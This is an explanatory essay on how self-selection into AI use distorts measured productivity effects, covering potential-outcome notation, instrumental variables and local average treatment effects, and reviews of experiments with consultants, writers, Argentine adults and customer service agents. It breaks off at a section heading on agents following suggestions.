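# Who chooses to rely on AI assistance, and how that choice shapes its measured benefits and risks

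## How the choice to use AI distorts what is measured

AI assistance means that a person does a job with the help of an AI system and remains responsible for the result. For example, a support agent might send a reply drafted by a language model, a radiologist might look at the marks a program has put on a scan, or a driver might let the car steer. Employers, researchers and regulators want to know how this help affects speed, quality and safety, and they rely mostly on two kinds of evidence. In experiments, researchers give the tool to some people and withhold it from others. In other studies, people choose whether to use the tool, and analysts compare users with non-users.

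Experiments and studies of voluntary use often disagree about who benefits from AI. When researchers assign the tool, weaker performers tend to gain most, which narrows the gap between weak and strong performers (the levelling effect). When people choose for themselves, those who already had an advantage tend to use it more. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) draws this contrast from a survey of the research. Both findings can be right, because people who use AI differ from people who do not, and the tasks they use it for differ from the tasks they do without it. This is selection into use, and economists worked out its arithmetic decades ago while studying schooling, job training and military service.

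### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

The textbook chapter *The Experimental Ideal* begins with the question of whether hospitals make people healthier. In a 2005 US health survey, the 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at an average of 2.79 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), compared with 2.07 for the 90,049 who had not. This difference makes hospitals look harmful, probably because sick people go to hospital and are still less healthy than everyone else when they come out, even if the treatment helped them.

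Some notation makes the mistake exact. For each person i, imagine two outcomes over the same period: Y(1), what the person would achieve with the tool, and Y(0), what the same person would achieve without it. The effect of the tool on that person is the difference:

individual effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Nobody can observe it, because a person either uses the tool in that period or does not. Averages are the most that anyone can hope for. The most ambitious of them is the average effect, the change in the mean if everyone in a population used the tool, compared with nobody using it:

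average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Here E stands for the mean over the whole population. Now let D be 1 for people who use the tool and 0 for people who do not, and read the upright bar as "among those with". A survey or a usage log yields the gap between users and non-users, and that gap has two parts:

E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + { E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] }

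gap = effect on users + prior difference

The identity comes from adding and subtracting the mean outcome that users would have had without the tool. The prior difference, which the textbook calls selection bias, is the gap in mean outcomes there would have been between users and non-users if nobody had had the tool. In the hospital data, this gap is large enough to hide any benefit from the treatment.

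### A firm of a hundred workers

The gap can be badly misleading, as a hypothetical firm shows. Without AI, its 50 novices each complete 60 tasks a month and its 50 experts each complete 100. The AI tool increases each novice's output by 18 tasks and reduces each expert's by 5, perhaps because reading its suggestions takes experts longer than doing the work. The average effect is therefore (50 × 18 − 50 × 5) / 100, or +6.5 tasks per worker each month.

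Suppose half the staff adopt the tool. The table shows the monthly figures for two cases, one where novices are more eager to use it and one where experts are.

| | Mostly novices use it | Mostly experts use it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 novices, 10 experts | 10 novices, 40 experts |
| Users' mean with AI | 81.4 | 91.6 |
| Users' mean if they had worked without it | 68 | 92 |
| Non-users' mean | 92 | 68 |
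| Gap between users and non-users | −10.6 | +23.6 |
| Effect on users | +13.4 | −0.4 |
| Prior difference | −24 | +24 |

The tool and the hundred workers are the same in both cases. In the first, users complete 10.6 fewer tasks than non-users, although AI raised their output by 13.4 tasks on average. In the second, users complete 23.6 more tasks than non-users, although AI reduced their output by 0.4. A manager who looked only at the gap between users and non-users would withdraw the tool in the first case, where it helps, and praise it in the second, where it does slight harm.

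In this firm, the manager could avoid the error by comparing novices with novices and experts with experts. Baseline performance, meaning how well each person did before having the tool, would be enough to sort them. But real workers also differ in ways that few firms record, such as their motivation or their workload that month, and comparing workers within groups corrects only for recorded differences.

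There is a further complication. Even a correct figure for the users, +13.4 in the first case, is not the average effect, because the workers who stayed away would have lost 0.4 each. Here the people who benefit most from the tool are also the likeliest to use it, which is selection on gains:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 0] > 0

The left-hand side is +13.8 when novices are keener and −13.8 when experts are, so the people who choose AI can also be those who gain less from it. Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues (2016), in *From LATE to MTE*, point out that the effects on users, on non-users and on everyone are the same if people do not know their own gain or do not act on it. Heckman, Urzua and Vytlacil (2006), in *Understanding Instrumental Variables in Models with Essential Heterogeneity*, study the opposite case, in which responses differ and people decide with at least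 partial knowledge of their own response.

There is some reason to doubt that people know how much AI will help them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with 2,691 participants on simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. People often chose AI when it was the less efficient option, and they overestimated the time and effort it saved them. Using it once also made them more likely to use it again within the session. These tasks leave little time to save, so people may judge better on longer work. Still, people choose AI based on the gain they expect, which may not match the actual gain.

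Whether novices or experts adopted the tool first matters when someone wants to change who uses it. Ordering the remaining 50 workers to adopt it would lower their mean output by 0.4 tasks if the early users were novices, but raise it by 13.4 if they were experts. To decide, the manager needs to know the effect on current non-users, but the usage log records only their output without AI.

### What a random offer recovers

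If the firm could draw lots and make the winners use AI while the losers went without, the prior difference would vanish apart from chance, and the gap would equal the average effect. Employers and researchers can seldom force people to that extent. They can draw lots for an offer, though, and leave each person free to take it or not. Let Z be 1 for people who receive the offer and 0 for the rest. The effect of access compares everyone who had the offer with everyone who did not, whatever they then did:

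effect of access = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

Medical researchers and economists call the effect of access the intention-to-treat effect. Suppose the firm has a second group of 100 workers with the same make-up, and flips a coin to decide which group receives the licences needed to open the tool. In the group with licences, 40 novices and 10 experts use the tool, and the mean across all 100 workers is 86.7 tasks. The mean in the other group is 80, so the effect of access is 6.7 tasks.

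The 50 workers who ignored their licences produced just what they would have produced anyway, so the whole difference comes from the half who used the tool. Dividing by that half gives 6.7 / 0.5 = 13.4, the true effect on users. Where experts are keener, access lowers the mean by 0.2, and −0.2 / 0.5 gives −0.4, again the true figure. The analyst did not have to know who was a novice. In general:

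effect of use = effect of access / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

The denominator is the share of people using the tool among those with the offer, minus the share among those without it. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved what this ratio measures when the tool affects people differently and they choose for themselves. Write D(1) for what a person would do with the offer and D(0) for what the same person would do without it. The ratio then equals

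E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D(1) = 1, D(0) = 0]

which is the mean effect among people who use the tool if they have the offer and otherwise do not. They named it the local average treatment effect. A random offer put to this purpose is an instrument, something that shifts use and has no other bearing on the outcome.

*Answering Causal Questions Using Observational Data* (2021), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the economics prize that Angrist and Imbens shared with David Card, sets out the four assumptions the proof needs. One is that the offer is as good as random, which a lottery ensures. Another is that the offer changes how many people use the tool. If it lifts use only from 50 to 52 per cent, the analyst must divide by 0.02, which multiplies any sampling error by fifty.

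The exclusion assumption, that the offer affects the outcome only through use, is harder to satisfy. Suppose the licence comes with a training day that adds one task a month for everyone who attends, whether or not they use the tool. The effect of access rises to 7.7 and the ratio to 15.4, so a direct effect of one task produces an error of two. Assigning licences by lottery doesn't prevent this, because the winners receive the training along with the licence. Researchers can look for signs of a direct effect. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated effects of use at Alibaba that were about four times the effect of access. They tested whether the offer changed anything for agents who never used the tool, and detected no effect.

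The last condition is monotonicity, which means that the offer may lead people to use the tool or leave their choice unchanged, but may not deter anyone from using it. Suppose that, out of every 100 workers, the offer draws in 30 who each gain 5 tasks and deters 10 who would otherwise have used the tool on a private account and gained 18 each. Access then lowers the mean by 0.3 tasks per worker, even though the tool helps everyone who uses it. Imbens and Angrist illustrate the problem with two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. If the more lenient official would reject anyone whom the stricter one would admit, comparing their applicants does not yield the programme's effect on any definite group. They call the condition fundamentally untestable, so researchers have to argue for it case by case.

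All four assume that one person's outcome does not depend on whether others use the tool, a premise the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences states only in a footnote. This assumption is harder to defend in an office. When a novice asks a chatbot instead of interrupting the expert at the next desk, the expert's output rises even though the expert is not using AI.

### Why the result covers only those whom the offer moved

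The local average treatment effect is called "local" because it covers only compliers, the people who use the tool if the lottery offers it to them and don't otherwise. Always-takers would use the tool with or without the offer, and never-takers would refuse it eitherway. Because the lottery doesn't change what these people do, it can't show how the tool affects them. Always-takers' outcomes without the tool are never observed, nor are never-takers' outcomes with it.

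The standard example is the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which ranked American men for military service by randomly drawn birth dates. Angrist used it to estimate how service affected later earnings. Most of the men who served in Vietnam had volunteered and would have served whatever their number, so the estimate applies to men who served because of their number and probably does not describe the volunteers.

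The same thing happens in the invented firm if 10 experts pay for the tool themselves. They use it, and lose 5 tasks each, in both groups. The group with licences still averages 86.7, while the other now averages 79.5. The effect of access is therefore 7.2 and the difference in use is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Dividing the first by the second gives 18, which is the effect on the 40 novices alone, because the experts' losses cancel out. Users as a whole gain 13.4, and the average effect is still 6.5. All three numbers are correct, and any of them could be reported as AI's effect on productivity.

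When nobody can use the tool without the offer, there are no always-takers, and the estimated effect of use is the average effect on users in the group that received the offer. A tool that runs only inside an employer's own system nearly meets this condition, but a general chatbot does not. The more people already have private chatbot accounts, the fewer will start using the tool because of an employer's offer. Researchers can estimate the share of people who use the tool because of the offer and describe their average characteristics, such as experience, but cannot identify them individually. A different offer, such as a cheaper licence or pressure from a manager, would lead different people to use the same tool and could produce a different estimate.

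### Four choices behind the word "use"

In practice, a person's use of AI involves at least four decisions, which distort measurements in different ways. The formulas treat them as a single yes-or-no choice.

In the example of the firm, the decision is whether to use AI at all. People can differ sharply in this choice even when the tool is free and everyone knows it is good. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed about 52,000 people on the chess site Lichess, where any player can have a program far stronger than any human review a finished game and mark the mistakes. Only 29 per cent did so for even one of their first 50 games against the site's bots.

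People also choose which tasks to use AI for, so a measured difference between assisted and unassisted work combines the tool's effect with differences that already existed between the tasks. Comparing each person only with themselves doesn't remove those task differences. Suppose a clerk writes short letters unaided in 20 minutes and uses AI for long ones, which take 30 minutes with it and would take 45 without it. In the log, assisted letters take 10 minutes longer than unassisted ones, even though the tool saves 15 minutes on each. The chess players asked for an analysis more often after games that had gone well for them, after 21 per cent of their wins and 11 per cent of their losses, and stronger players were more willing to look at a loss.

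That selectivity affected how much the players seemed to learn. Across all analysed games, Riedl and Bogert found no link between past feedback and later accuracy of play. When they separated the games, feedback on losses was associated with slightly better play and feedback on wins with slightly worse play. Both links disappeared once they corrected for self-selection, and they conclude that motivated players would have improved as much without the program. This correction is weaker than random assignment. One of its instruments was whether the player had ever used the feature before, which itself depends on motivation. Another was how many games other people analysed that day. The study therefore gives good evidence that motivated and skilled players are more likely to choose feedback on losses, but weaker evidence that the feedback has no benefit.

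Users also choose how far to defer to AI. They can accept its output, check it, rewrite it or discard it, and accepting output they should have rejected or checked is over-reliance. *Verified, not generated* (2026) links this choice to the split in the research. In the studies it reviews where AI narrowed gaps between users, the AI either supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or worked on tasks where its output was reliably good. In those where AI widened gaps or did harm, users had to decide for themselves what to accept. Y(1), what a person achieves with AI, therefore depends on how that person uses the tool as well as on the tool itself.

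When researchers randomly offer people an AI assistant, those people still choose how to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI. The gains were concentrated among participants who had asked for explanations, while those who had let the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, asking for explanations may not have caused this difference. As Fan notes, the stronger or more motivated learners may have preferred explanations.

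Researchers address this by randomising the design of the tool. In a trial of about a thousand high-school students, which Fan also reviews, Bastani and colleagues gave some students a plain GPT-4 tutor and others a version that offered hints instead of solutions. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the plain tutor scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without AI. Those with the hint version scored 127 per cent higher on practice problems and showed no detectable loss on the exam. The researchers assigned the interface, but each student still decided how much of the thinking to leave to the AI.

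The remaining decision, whether to take part in the study, comes before random assignment. A trial that takes the tool away from half its participants will deter people who depend on it. If all 50 experts in the invented firm signed up but only 10 of the novices did, a perfectly run experiment in which everyone followed their assignment would find that AI reduces output by 1.2 tasks a month, when the true average effect is an increase of 6.5. Studies that don't rely on volunteers can also have selective samples. According to Fan, AI companies' logs cover millions of conversations, but these are mostly by skilled workers and don't show what anyone learned. The controlled experiments on learning do measure this, but they have at most about a thousand participants, mostly students and novices.

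## Experiments that assign the tool: consultants, quiz takers and adults of differing education

Much of the evidence that AI helps weaker performers most comes from short experiments in which researchers give everyone the same work and randomly choose who may use AI. Random assignment removes prior differences between users and non-users. But "weaker" only means weaker than the other people in the study, and how much AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers also depends on how the researchers mark the work.

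### Consultants and professional writers

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) analyses the work of 758 early-career consultants in a well-known 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. Each consultant first did a task unaided to measure baseline performance, and was then randomly assigned to one of three groups: no AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 model, or GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to prompt it. Of those with access, 97.6 per cent used the model at least once, so the effect of access and the effect of use are almost the same here.

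About half of the consultants planned a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, from first ideas to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this work well from simple prompts. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which consultants had used AI. The average grade was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 alone, and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the guidance. Consultants with AI also completed more of the steps and reached the last one about a quarter sooner.

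Consultants in the lower half at baseline improved by about 43 per cent with AI and those in the upper half by about 17 per cent, according to the economist Guy Lichtinger's summary in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*. These figures probably exaggerate how much AI narrows the gap. They compare consultants' scores with AI to their own earlier scores without it, and any score on a single task is partly luck. Consultants who had a bad day on the first task land in the lower half and tend to do better next time with or without AI, while lucky ones tend to slip back. The same gain is also a larger percentage of a lower starting score, so a gain of 1.5 points is 50 per cent of 3 but 30 per cent of 5.

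A control group can show how much of the convergence is due to luck. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang report an early 2023 experiment that had one. The participants were 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, who each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. Between tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the rest signed up for an unrelated text editor. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. Luck weakens both correlations, so the difference between them is good evidence that ChatGPT narrowed the gaps. With ChatGPT, writers with low first grades gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while the grades of those who started high did not change.

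The way people used ChatGPT largely explains this. A third of the group with access handed in its first answer unedited, and most of those who did edit stopped within two minutes of pasting in the text. Users' grades were no higher on average than the grades evaluators gave to raw ChatGPT output. A simple sketch shows why gaps shrink in such a case. Suppose AI alone would score M, a person alone would score Y(0), and the person's assisted work is a blend in which AI has weight w, between 0 and 1:

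Y(1) = (1 − w) × Y(0) + w × M

gain = Y(1) − Y(0) = w × (M − Y(0))

If everyone gives AI the same weight, the gap between any two people shrinks by the fraction w, however good or bad the AI is. Scores rise for people who would have scored below M and fall for those who would have scored above it. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, w was close to 1 for most users, which makes levelling nearly automatic. The sketch leaves out people who combine their own knowledge with AI's to produce something better than either. It does allow for gaps that narrow partly because strong performers get worse. *Leveling Up or Leveling Down?* reports this pattern in business school exams, where low performers improved with AI and high performers declined on loosely defined questions under time pressure.

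### When the model was wrong

The other 373 consultants worked on a problem for which M was low. They had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would answer incorrectly if a consultant simply gave it the materials and the instructions.

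Without AI, 84.5 per cent of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those given GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those given GPT-4 and the prompting guidance. The guidance may have reduced accuracy further, but the evidence is fairly weak, as the difference between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Consultants with AI also spent less time on the case, 18 per cent less without the guidance and 30 per cent less with it.

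Dell'Acqua and colleagues then asked graders who did not know the right answer to rate how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. The less accurate groups received higher average ratings: 5.9 out of 10 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and guidance. If the recommendations had been marked only on clear argument and not on the choice of brand, this task would have looked like another success for AI.

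Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI wrote more persuasive recommendations. This comparison may suffer from selection bias, because only about 15 per cent of consultants chose wrongly without AI, compared with 30 to 40 per cent with it. Those who chose wrongly with AI probably included able people who would have been right without it and would have written well anyway. The comparison across all consultants doesn't have this problem.

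The researchers picked this case because GPT-4 failed it, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result doesn't show which tasks current models fail. It is better evidence about people, because many of these consultants accepted a fluent wrong answer even though they were working in their own field, with bonuses partly at stake, on the kind of problem their firm uses in job interviews.

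### Hiring narrows the range before the experiment begins

Boston Consulting Group accepts around 1 per cent of applicants, so even the lower-performing half of its consultants would, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues remark, look extremely skilled almost anywhere else. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues argue that selection limits experiments inside firms generally. Employers hire people who can do the job and give them work that suits them, which removes most of the variation in education before an experiment begins.

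Suppose unaided skill among adults runs from 0 to 100 and a firm hires only people above 90. An experiment there might find that AI halves the gap between the firm's best and worst employees, from 10 points to 5. That result would not show how AI affects someone at 40, who might gain far more or might be unable to tell whether the AI's answer made sense. Comparing employees with and without degrees would not help much either, because a firm that hires a few people without degrees probably chooses unusually able ones. The experiment assigns AI at random, but only among people the firm has already selected.

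Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina through survey companies. The less-educated group had a high-school diploma and had completed less than half of a further qualification, if any. The more-educated group had completed more than half or all of one. Everyone replied to an email from a fictional boss who asked what had gone wrong in a business and how to fix it. The information they needed was in a short report with text, a table and a chart. Some participants, chosen at random, received an assistant built on GPT-4.1 with the report already loaded. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. The table gives mean scores in standard deviations, relative to the average for less-educated participants who had no assistant.

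| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, no assistant | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Main task, with assistant | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Later questions, never had assistant | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later questions, had assistant earlier | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap between the education groups on the main task, and the remainder was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. These are the effects of having access to the assistant rather than of using it. In the group with access, 84 per cent used the assistant, and the researchers suspect that 13 per cent of the others secretly used AI. Access raised use by about 70 percentage points at both levels of education, so estimating the effects of use would multiply both groups' gains by about 1.4, and the less educated would still gain more.

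Much of the gap between more- and less-educated participants returned on later questions, which they answered without the assistant. Less-educated participants who had used it earlier did slightly better on these questions than those who had not, so they had kept some benefit from the work they did with it. But the gap on these questions narrowed only from 0.30 to 0.20, which could easily be chance. The main task is the relevant measure for an employer who will always provide the tool, but the later questions matter more for judging whether people have become more equal in skill, and they provide little evidence of that.

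Selection also affected the experiment run outside the firm. Only 65 per cent of the eligible people who started it finished, and the requirement to use a personal computer disproportionately excluded less educated people. Those who remained were comfortable enough using a keyboard to attempt a demanding written task.

A British experiment seems to contradict the Argentine result. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, gave 1,041 working-age adults three text-based tasks, encouraging some to use ChatGPT and telling others not to. ChatGPT improved the answers on every task and narrowed differences within most occupational groups, but not between occupations or education levels. Older people gained less than younger ones. Cruces and colleagues, citing a later version of the study, note that education made no difference to unaided performance on those tasks. If so,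 there was no education gap for ChatGPT to close. This does not explain the age difference, which suggests that a study of young consultants would miss disadvantages found in a general sample.

### Why it helps to know how good you are

The sketch above used the same w for everyone. People would do better to rely on AI more when it is more likely than they are to be right, but to do that they need a fair idea of how often they are right themselves. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured this self-knowledge, called calibration, separately from ability in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They showed 732 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked them to estimate the probability that the person in each was over 21. An AI prediction appeared beside half of the photographs for 493 participants, and the other 239 never saw one. The researchers told those with AI that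 the AI was better than the average person at this task but worse than the best. It was in fact as accurate as the top 6 per cent of people working alone.

To measure each participant's skills, the researchers used only the photographs for which nobody had AI. Let B be the stated probability that the person in a photograph is over 21. R is 1 if B falls on the correct side of 50 per cent, 0 if it falls on the wrong side and 0.5 if it is exactly 50 per cent. K is the participant's confidence, the larger of B and 1 − B. With E now standing for the mean over one participant's photographs:

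ability = E[R]

calibration = −|E[R] − E[K]|

A participant who is right about 60 per cent of the photographs but 80 per cent confident on average has a calibration of −0.20. With an average confidence of 62 per cent, the same participant would score −0.02, close to the perfect score of zero. The measure is coarse because overconfidence on some photographs can cancel out underconfidence on others, but Caplin and colleagues obtained similar results with an alternative measure.

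They then estimated the gain from AI on the remaining photographs, by comparison with the people who never saw its predictions. Because skill and gain come from different photographs, and there is a control group, a run of luck at baseline cannot produce the levelling that it may have produced among the consultants. AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average, from 65.5 per cent. The gain varied with ability and calibration, each measured in standard deviations from the mean, roughly as follows:

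gain = 6.16 − 2.16 × ability + 1.35 × calibration

Putting in values one standard deviation above and below the mean gives these gains in percentage points:

| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| High ability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

People of low ability have the most to gain from the AI's judgement, and those who know their ability is low are more willing to follow it. Overconfidence and underconfidence lead to different mistakes. More confident participants did relatively badly on photographs where the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, and less confident ones did relatively badly where it was wrong. Overconfidence was far more common. Almost 80 per cent of participants were more confident than their accuracy justified, and 68 per cent of those with AI would have done better by copying its answer every time.

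Caplin and colleagues also estimated how far AI would narrow the gaps if everyone were perfectly calibrated. They used their fitted equation to predict each participant's accuracy and measured inequality as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. AI reduced this distance from 5.84 percentage points to 3.86, a fall of 34 per cent. They then repeated the predictions with everyone's confidence set equal to their accuracy. The distance without AI hardly changed, at 5.80, because knowing how often you misjudge faces doesn't make you better at judging them. The distance with AI dropped to 2.30, which is 61 per cent below the original 5.84. Perfect calibration narrowed the gap further because participants of low ability also tended to be the worst calibrated, so the correction helped them most.

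The 61 per cent is a projection, because the researchers did not improve anyone's calibration. Well-calibrated people may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they work, though it is some reassurance that adding scores from a reasoning test left the estimate for calibration almost unchanged. The projection also assumes that the straight-line relationship holds up to perfect calibration, and few participants were near it. Knowing how good the AI is would also be harder in most jobs than in the face-judging task, where participants learned this in advance. The consultants, for example, had to judge for themselves whether GPT-4 could handle the brand case.

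### Skill at handling the tool

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, argue that a general skill at working with AI now matters more than knowledge of the subject. They call this skill AI interaction competence and define it as the ability to write good prompts, check the output and refine it. They asked 179 students, mostly in engineering, to teach themselves about large language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. On the exam that followed, the ChatGPT group earned 56 per cent of the points and the others 48 per cent. Students' skill at working with AI predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, but their college grades and scores on an earlier test did not. Beginners gained more than advanced students only if they were skilled at working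 with AI.

This result should be treated as provisional for several reasons. The sample was so small that failing to detect a role for prior knowledge is weak evidence that it has none. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group with it. If the most enthusiastic and skilled chatbot users were the most likely to leave when they could not use one, the skill would look more valuable than it is. Anand and Idan also give inconsistent accounts of how they measured this skill. They list it among the students' self-ratings, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour and never asked for a self-assessment. Finally, because the exam was about language models, experience with chatbots may have helped students with the subject as well as with the tool.

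A larger experiment in Germany had broadly similar results. Brosch, Langer and colleagues, in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, gave 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools either a ChatGPT Pro account or no internet access. AI raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, roughly doubling them. Apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median generally gained more. This difference came mainly from their answers about using AI effectively, and less from those about understanding how it works. Gains did not vary systematically with apprentices' schooling before their training.

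That last finding does not fit easily with the Argentine result, where the gain differed greatly by education. One possible reason is that the apprentices had all reached the final year of the same kind of training, which would narrow the range of skill much as hiring does. Self-rated literacy is also an imprecise measure, and people who rate themselves highly may be more able or more interested in computers. The chat logs from Argentina offer some direct evidence that how people use the assistant matters. Participants at both levels of education sent it about three messages each, but the more educated gave more detailed instructions, and the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste its entire text into their answer. This may be why a small gap remained between the two groups.

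### Ceilings, easy tasks and polished prose

The marking scale can also cause levelling, because a person who already scores 9 out of 10 can gain only one point. In Argentina, among participants with the assistant, 21 per cent of the more educated and 13 per cent of the less educated scored 9.75 or above. The ceiling may therefore have limited some gains at the top, but most people in both groups had room to improve.

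Speed has no such ceiling, and the levelling effect is hard to find there. Strong writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment got the same grades with ChatGPT as without it, but strong and weak writers alike finished about ten minutes sooner. In Argentina the assistant saved more-educated participants about a minute and a half and less-educated ones about a minute, a difference that could be due to chance. Strong performers whose quality scores don't improve may still get a good deal more done per hour.

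Easy tasks raise a different doubt, which depends on whether the task is easy for people or for AI. Even on two tasks deliberately set beyond the apprentices' curriculum, AI raised scores by 26 to 31 points, partly because more apprentices submitted an answer. These tasks were hard for apprentices but manageable for ChatGPT. The consultants' brand case was the reverse, since most of them could solve it alone and GPT-4 misled them. Nearly all the experiments that report levelling used work that the AI could do well from a short, self-contained prompt, and in Argentina 64 per cent of those who used the assistant submitted its text in full. Levelling on such tasks is weak evidence about work where someone must first decide what the problem is.

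A serious concern with Noy and Zhang's experiment is that higher scores may reflect more polished writing rather than better content, because the tasks did not demand precise factual accuracy and the evaluators did not check facts. This is less of a concern in the Argentine experiment, where Cruces and colleagues scored content and writing separately and found that the gap between the education groups narrowed in both. With the assistant, the two groups also became almost equally likely to identify the real cause of the business problem, which better writing alone would not explain. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini marked the answers, and its scores might be biased towards AI-written text, but two economics students marked a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and their scores agreed closely with the model's.

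### What an assigned tool leaves out

In these experiments, people had the tool open on the screen or could get it after a short registration, often with a tutorial and a bonus for good work. In the three that report a figure, between 80 and 98 per cent of people used it. Two weeks after Noy and Zhang's experiment, only 34 per cent of the people who had been given ChatGPT had used it at work in the previous week, compared with 18 per cent of the control group. After two months the figures were 42 and 27 per cent. About a third of the non-users said it was of no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their company or customers. The others had no account, did not know about it, or could not use it at work. These figures come from the first months after ChatGPT's release and are far out of date as measures of take-up, but they show how much use can fall once an experiment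 ends.

People who choose to use AI are not necessarily the best at using it. Among Anand and Idan's students, the correlation between preferring to study with language models and being skilled with them was only 0.26. Some who preferred the models used them poorly, and some skilled students preferred lectures and other people. When Caplin and colleagues gave participants AI advice, weak performers who overrated themselves got less out of it. If such people also see less reason to seek advice, voluntary use would narrow performance gaps less than assigned use does, but no experiment described here tests this.

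The experiments also fix what people work on. Lichtinger points out that junior and senior staff usually do different tasks, so a study that gives both the same memo to write cannot show whether AI helps more with the junior's work or the senior's. It also cannot show whether a firm stops hiring juniors because AI can write the memo. At work, people may also be free to ignore what the AI suggests, as the customer service agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues could. Or they may have to decide what to ask it, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs studied by Otis and colleagues did. Otis and colleagues found that strong performers among these entrepreneurs gained and weak ones lost.

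## Customer service agents who could ignore the suggestions

Customer service chat is well suited to studying AI assistance because the software records every message and many customers rate the result. In two large field studies, an assistant suggested replies and human agents chose which to send. Both studies report that weaker agents gained most and that the best agents' work got slightly to markedly worse. The evidence for the gains is much stronger than the evidence for the harm.

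### A rollout that managers controlled

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses about payroll, tax and similar matters. Their employer, a Fortune 500 software company, introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. During a chat, only the agent saw the assistant's suggested replies and links to technical documents. The developer had trained the assistant on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers, so a new agent who followed its suggestions was to some extent copying the firm's best agents.

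Managers chose which agents to send for training and when, so the 1,636 agents who received access were not randomly selected. The developer had only two trainers, and the budget capped the number of users. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never had it. But the agents who received it had been resolving 2.0 an hour before they got it, so 0.3 of the 0.8 gap existed before anyone used AI.

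Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the change in each agent's output after gaining access with the change over the same months among agents without it. After adjusting for agents' experience, they estimated that access raised output by 0.30 problems solved an hour, or 15 per cent. This estimate would be wrong if managers had chosen to give access to agents who were about to improve anyway. To check, the researchers replaced each agent's own start date with the dates when the first people in the agent's company, office and team got access, and the estimate rose to 0.55. The firm had also run a pilot that randomly gave access to about half of some 50 agents. Its results were similar, but data on the control group were missing, so the researchers had to compare the treated agents with everyone else, which loses most of the advantage of randomising.

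Most of the gain was in speed. Chats, which lasted about 40 minutes on average, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems resolved and the average satisfaction score hardly changed.

The effects varied widely between agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents on an index of speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. Output rose by 36 per cent among the lowest-ranked fifth and did not change detectably among the highest, whose resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Gains were also larger for newer agents. Those in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year in the job showed no gain.

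The most convincing evidence about beginners comes from their progress over time. All agents started by resolving around 1.8 problems an hour. Those who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months. A third group, which got access in their fifth month, improved at the slower rate until then and at the faster rate afterwards. This makes it unlikely that the assistant's users improved faster only because managers had given it to quicker learners.

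### Who followed the suggestions

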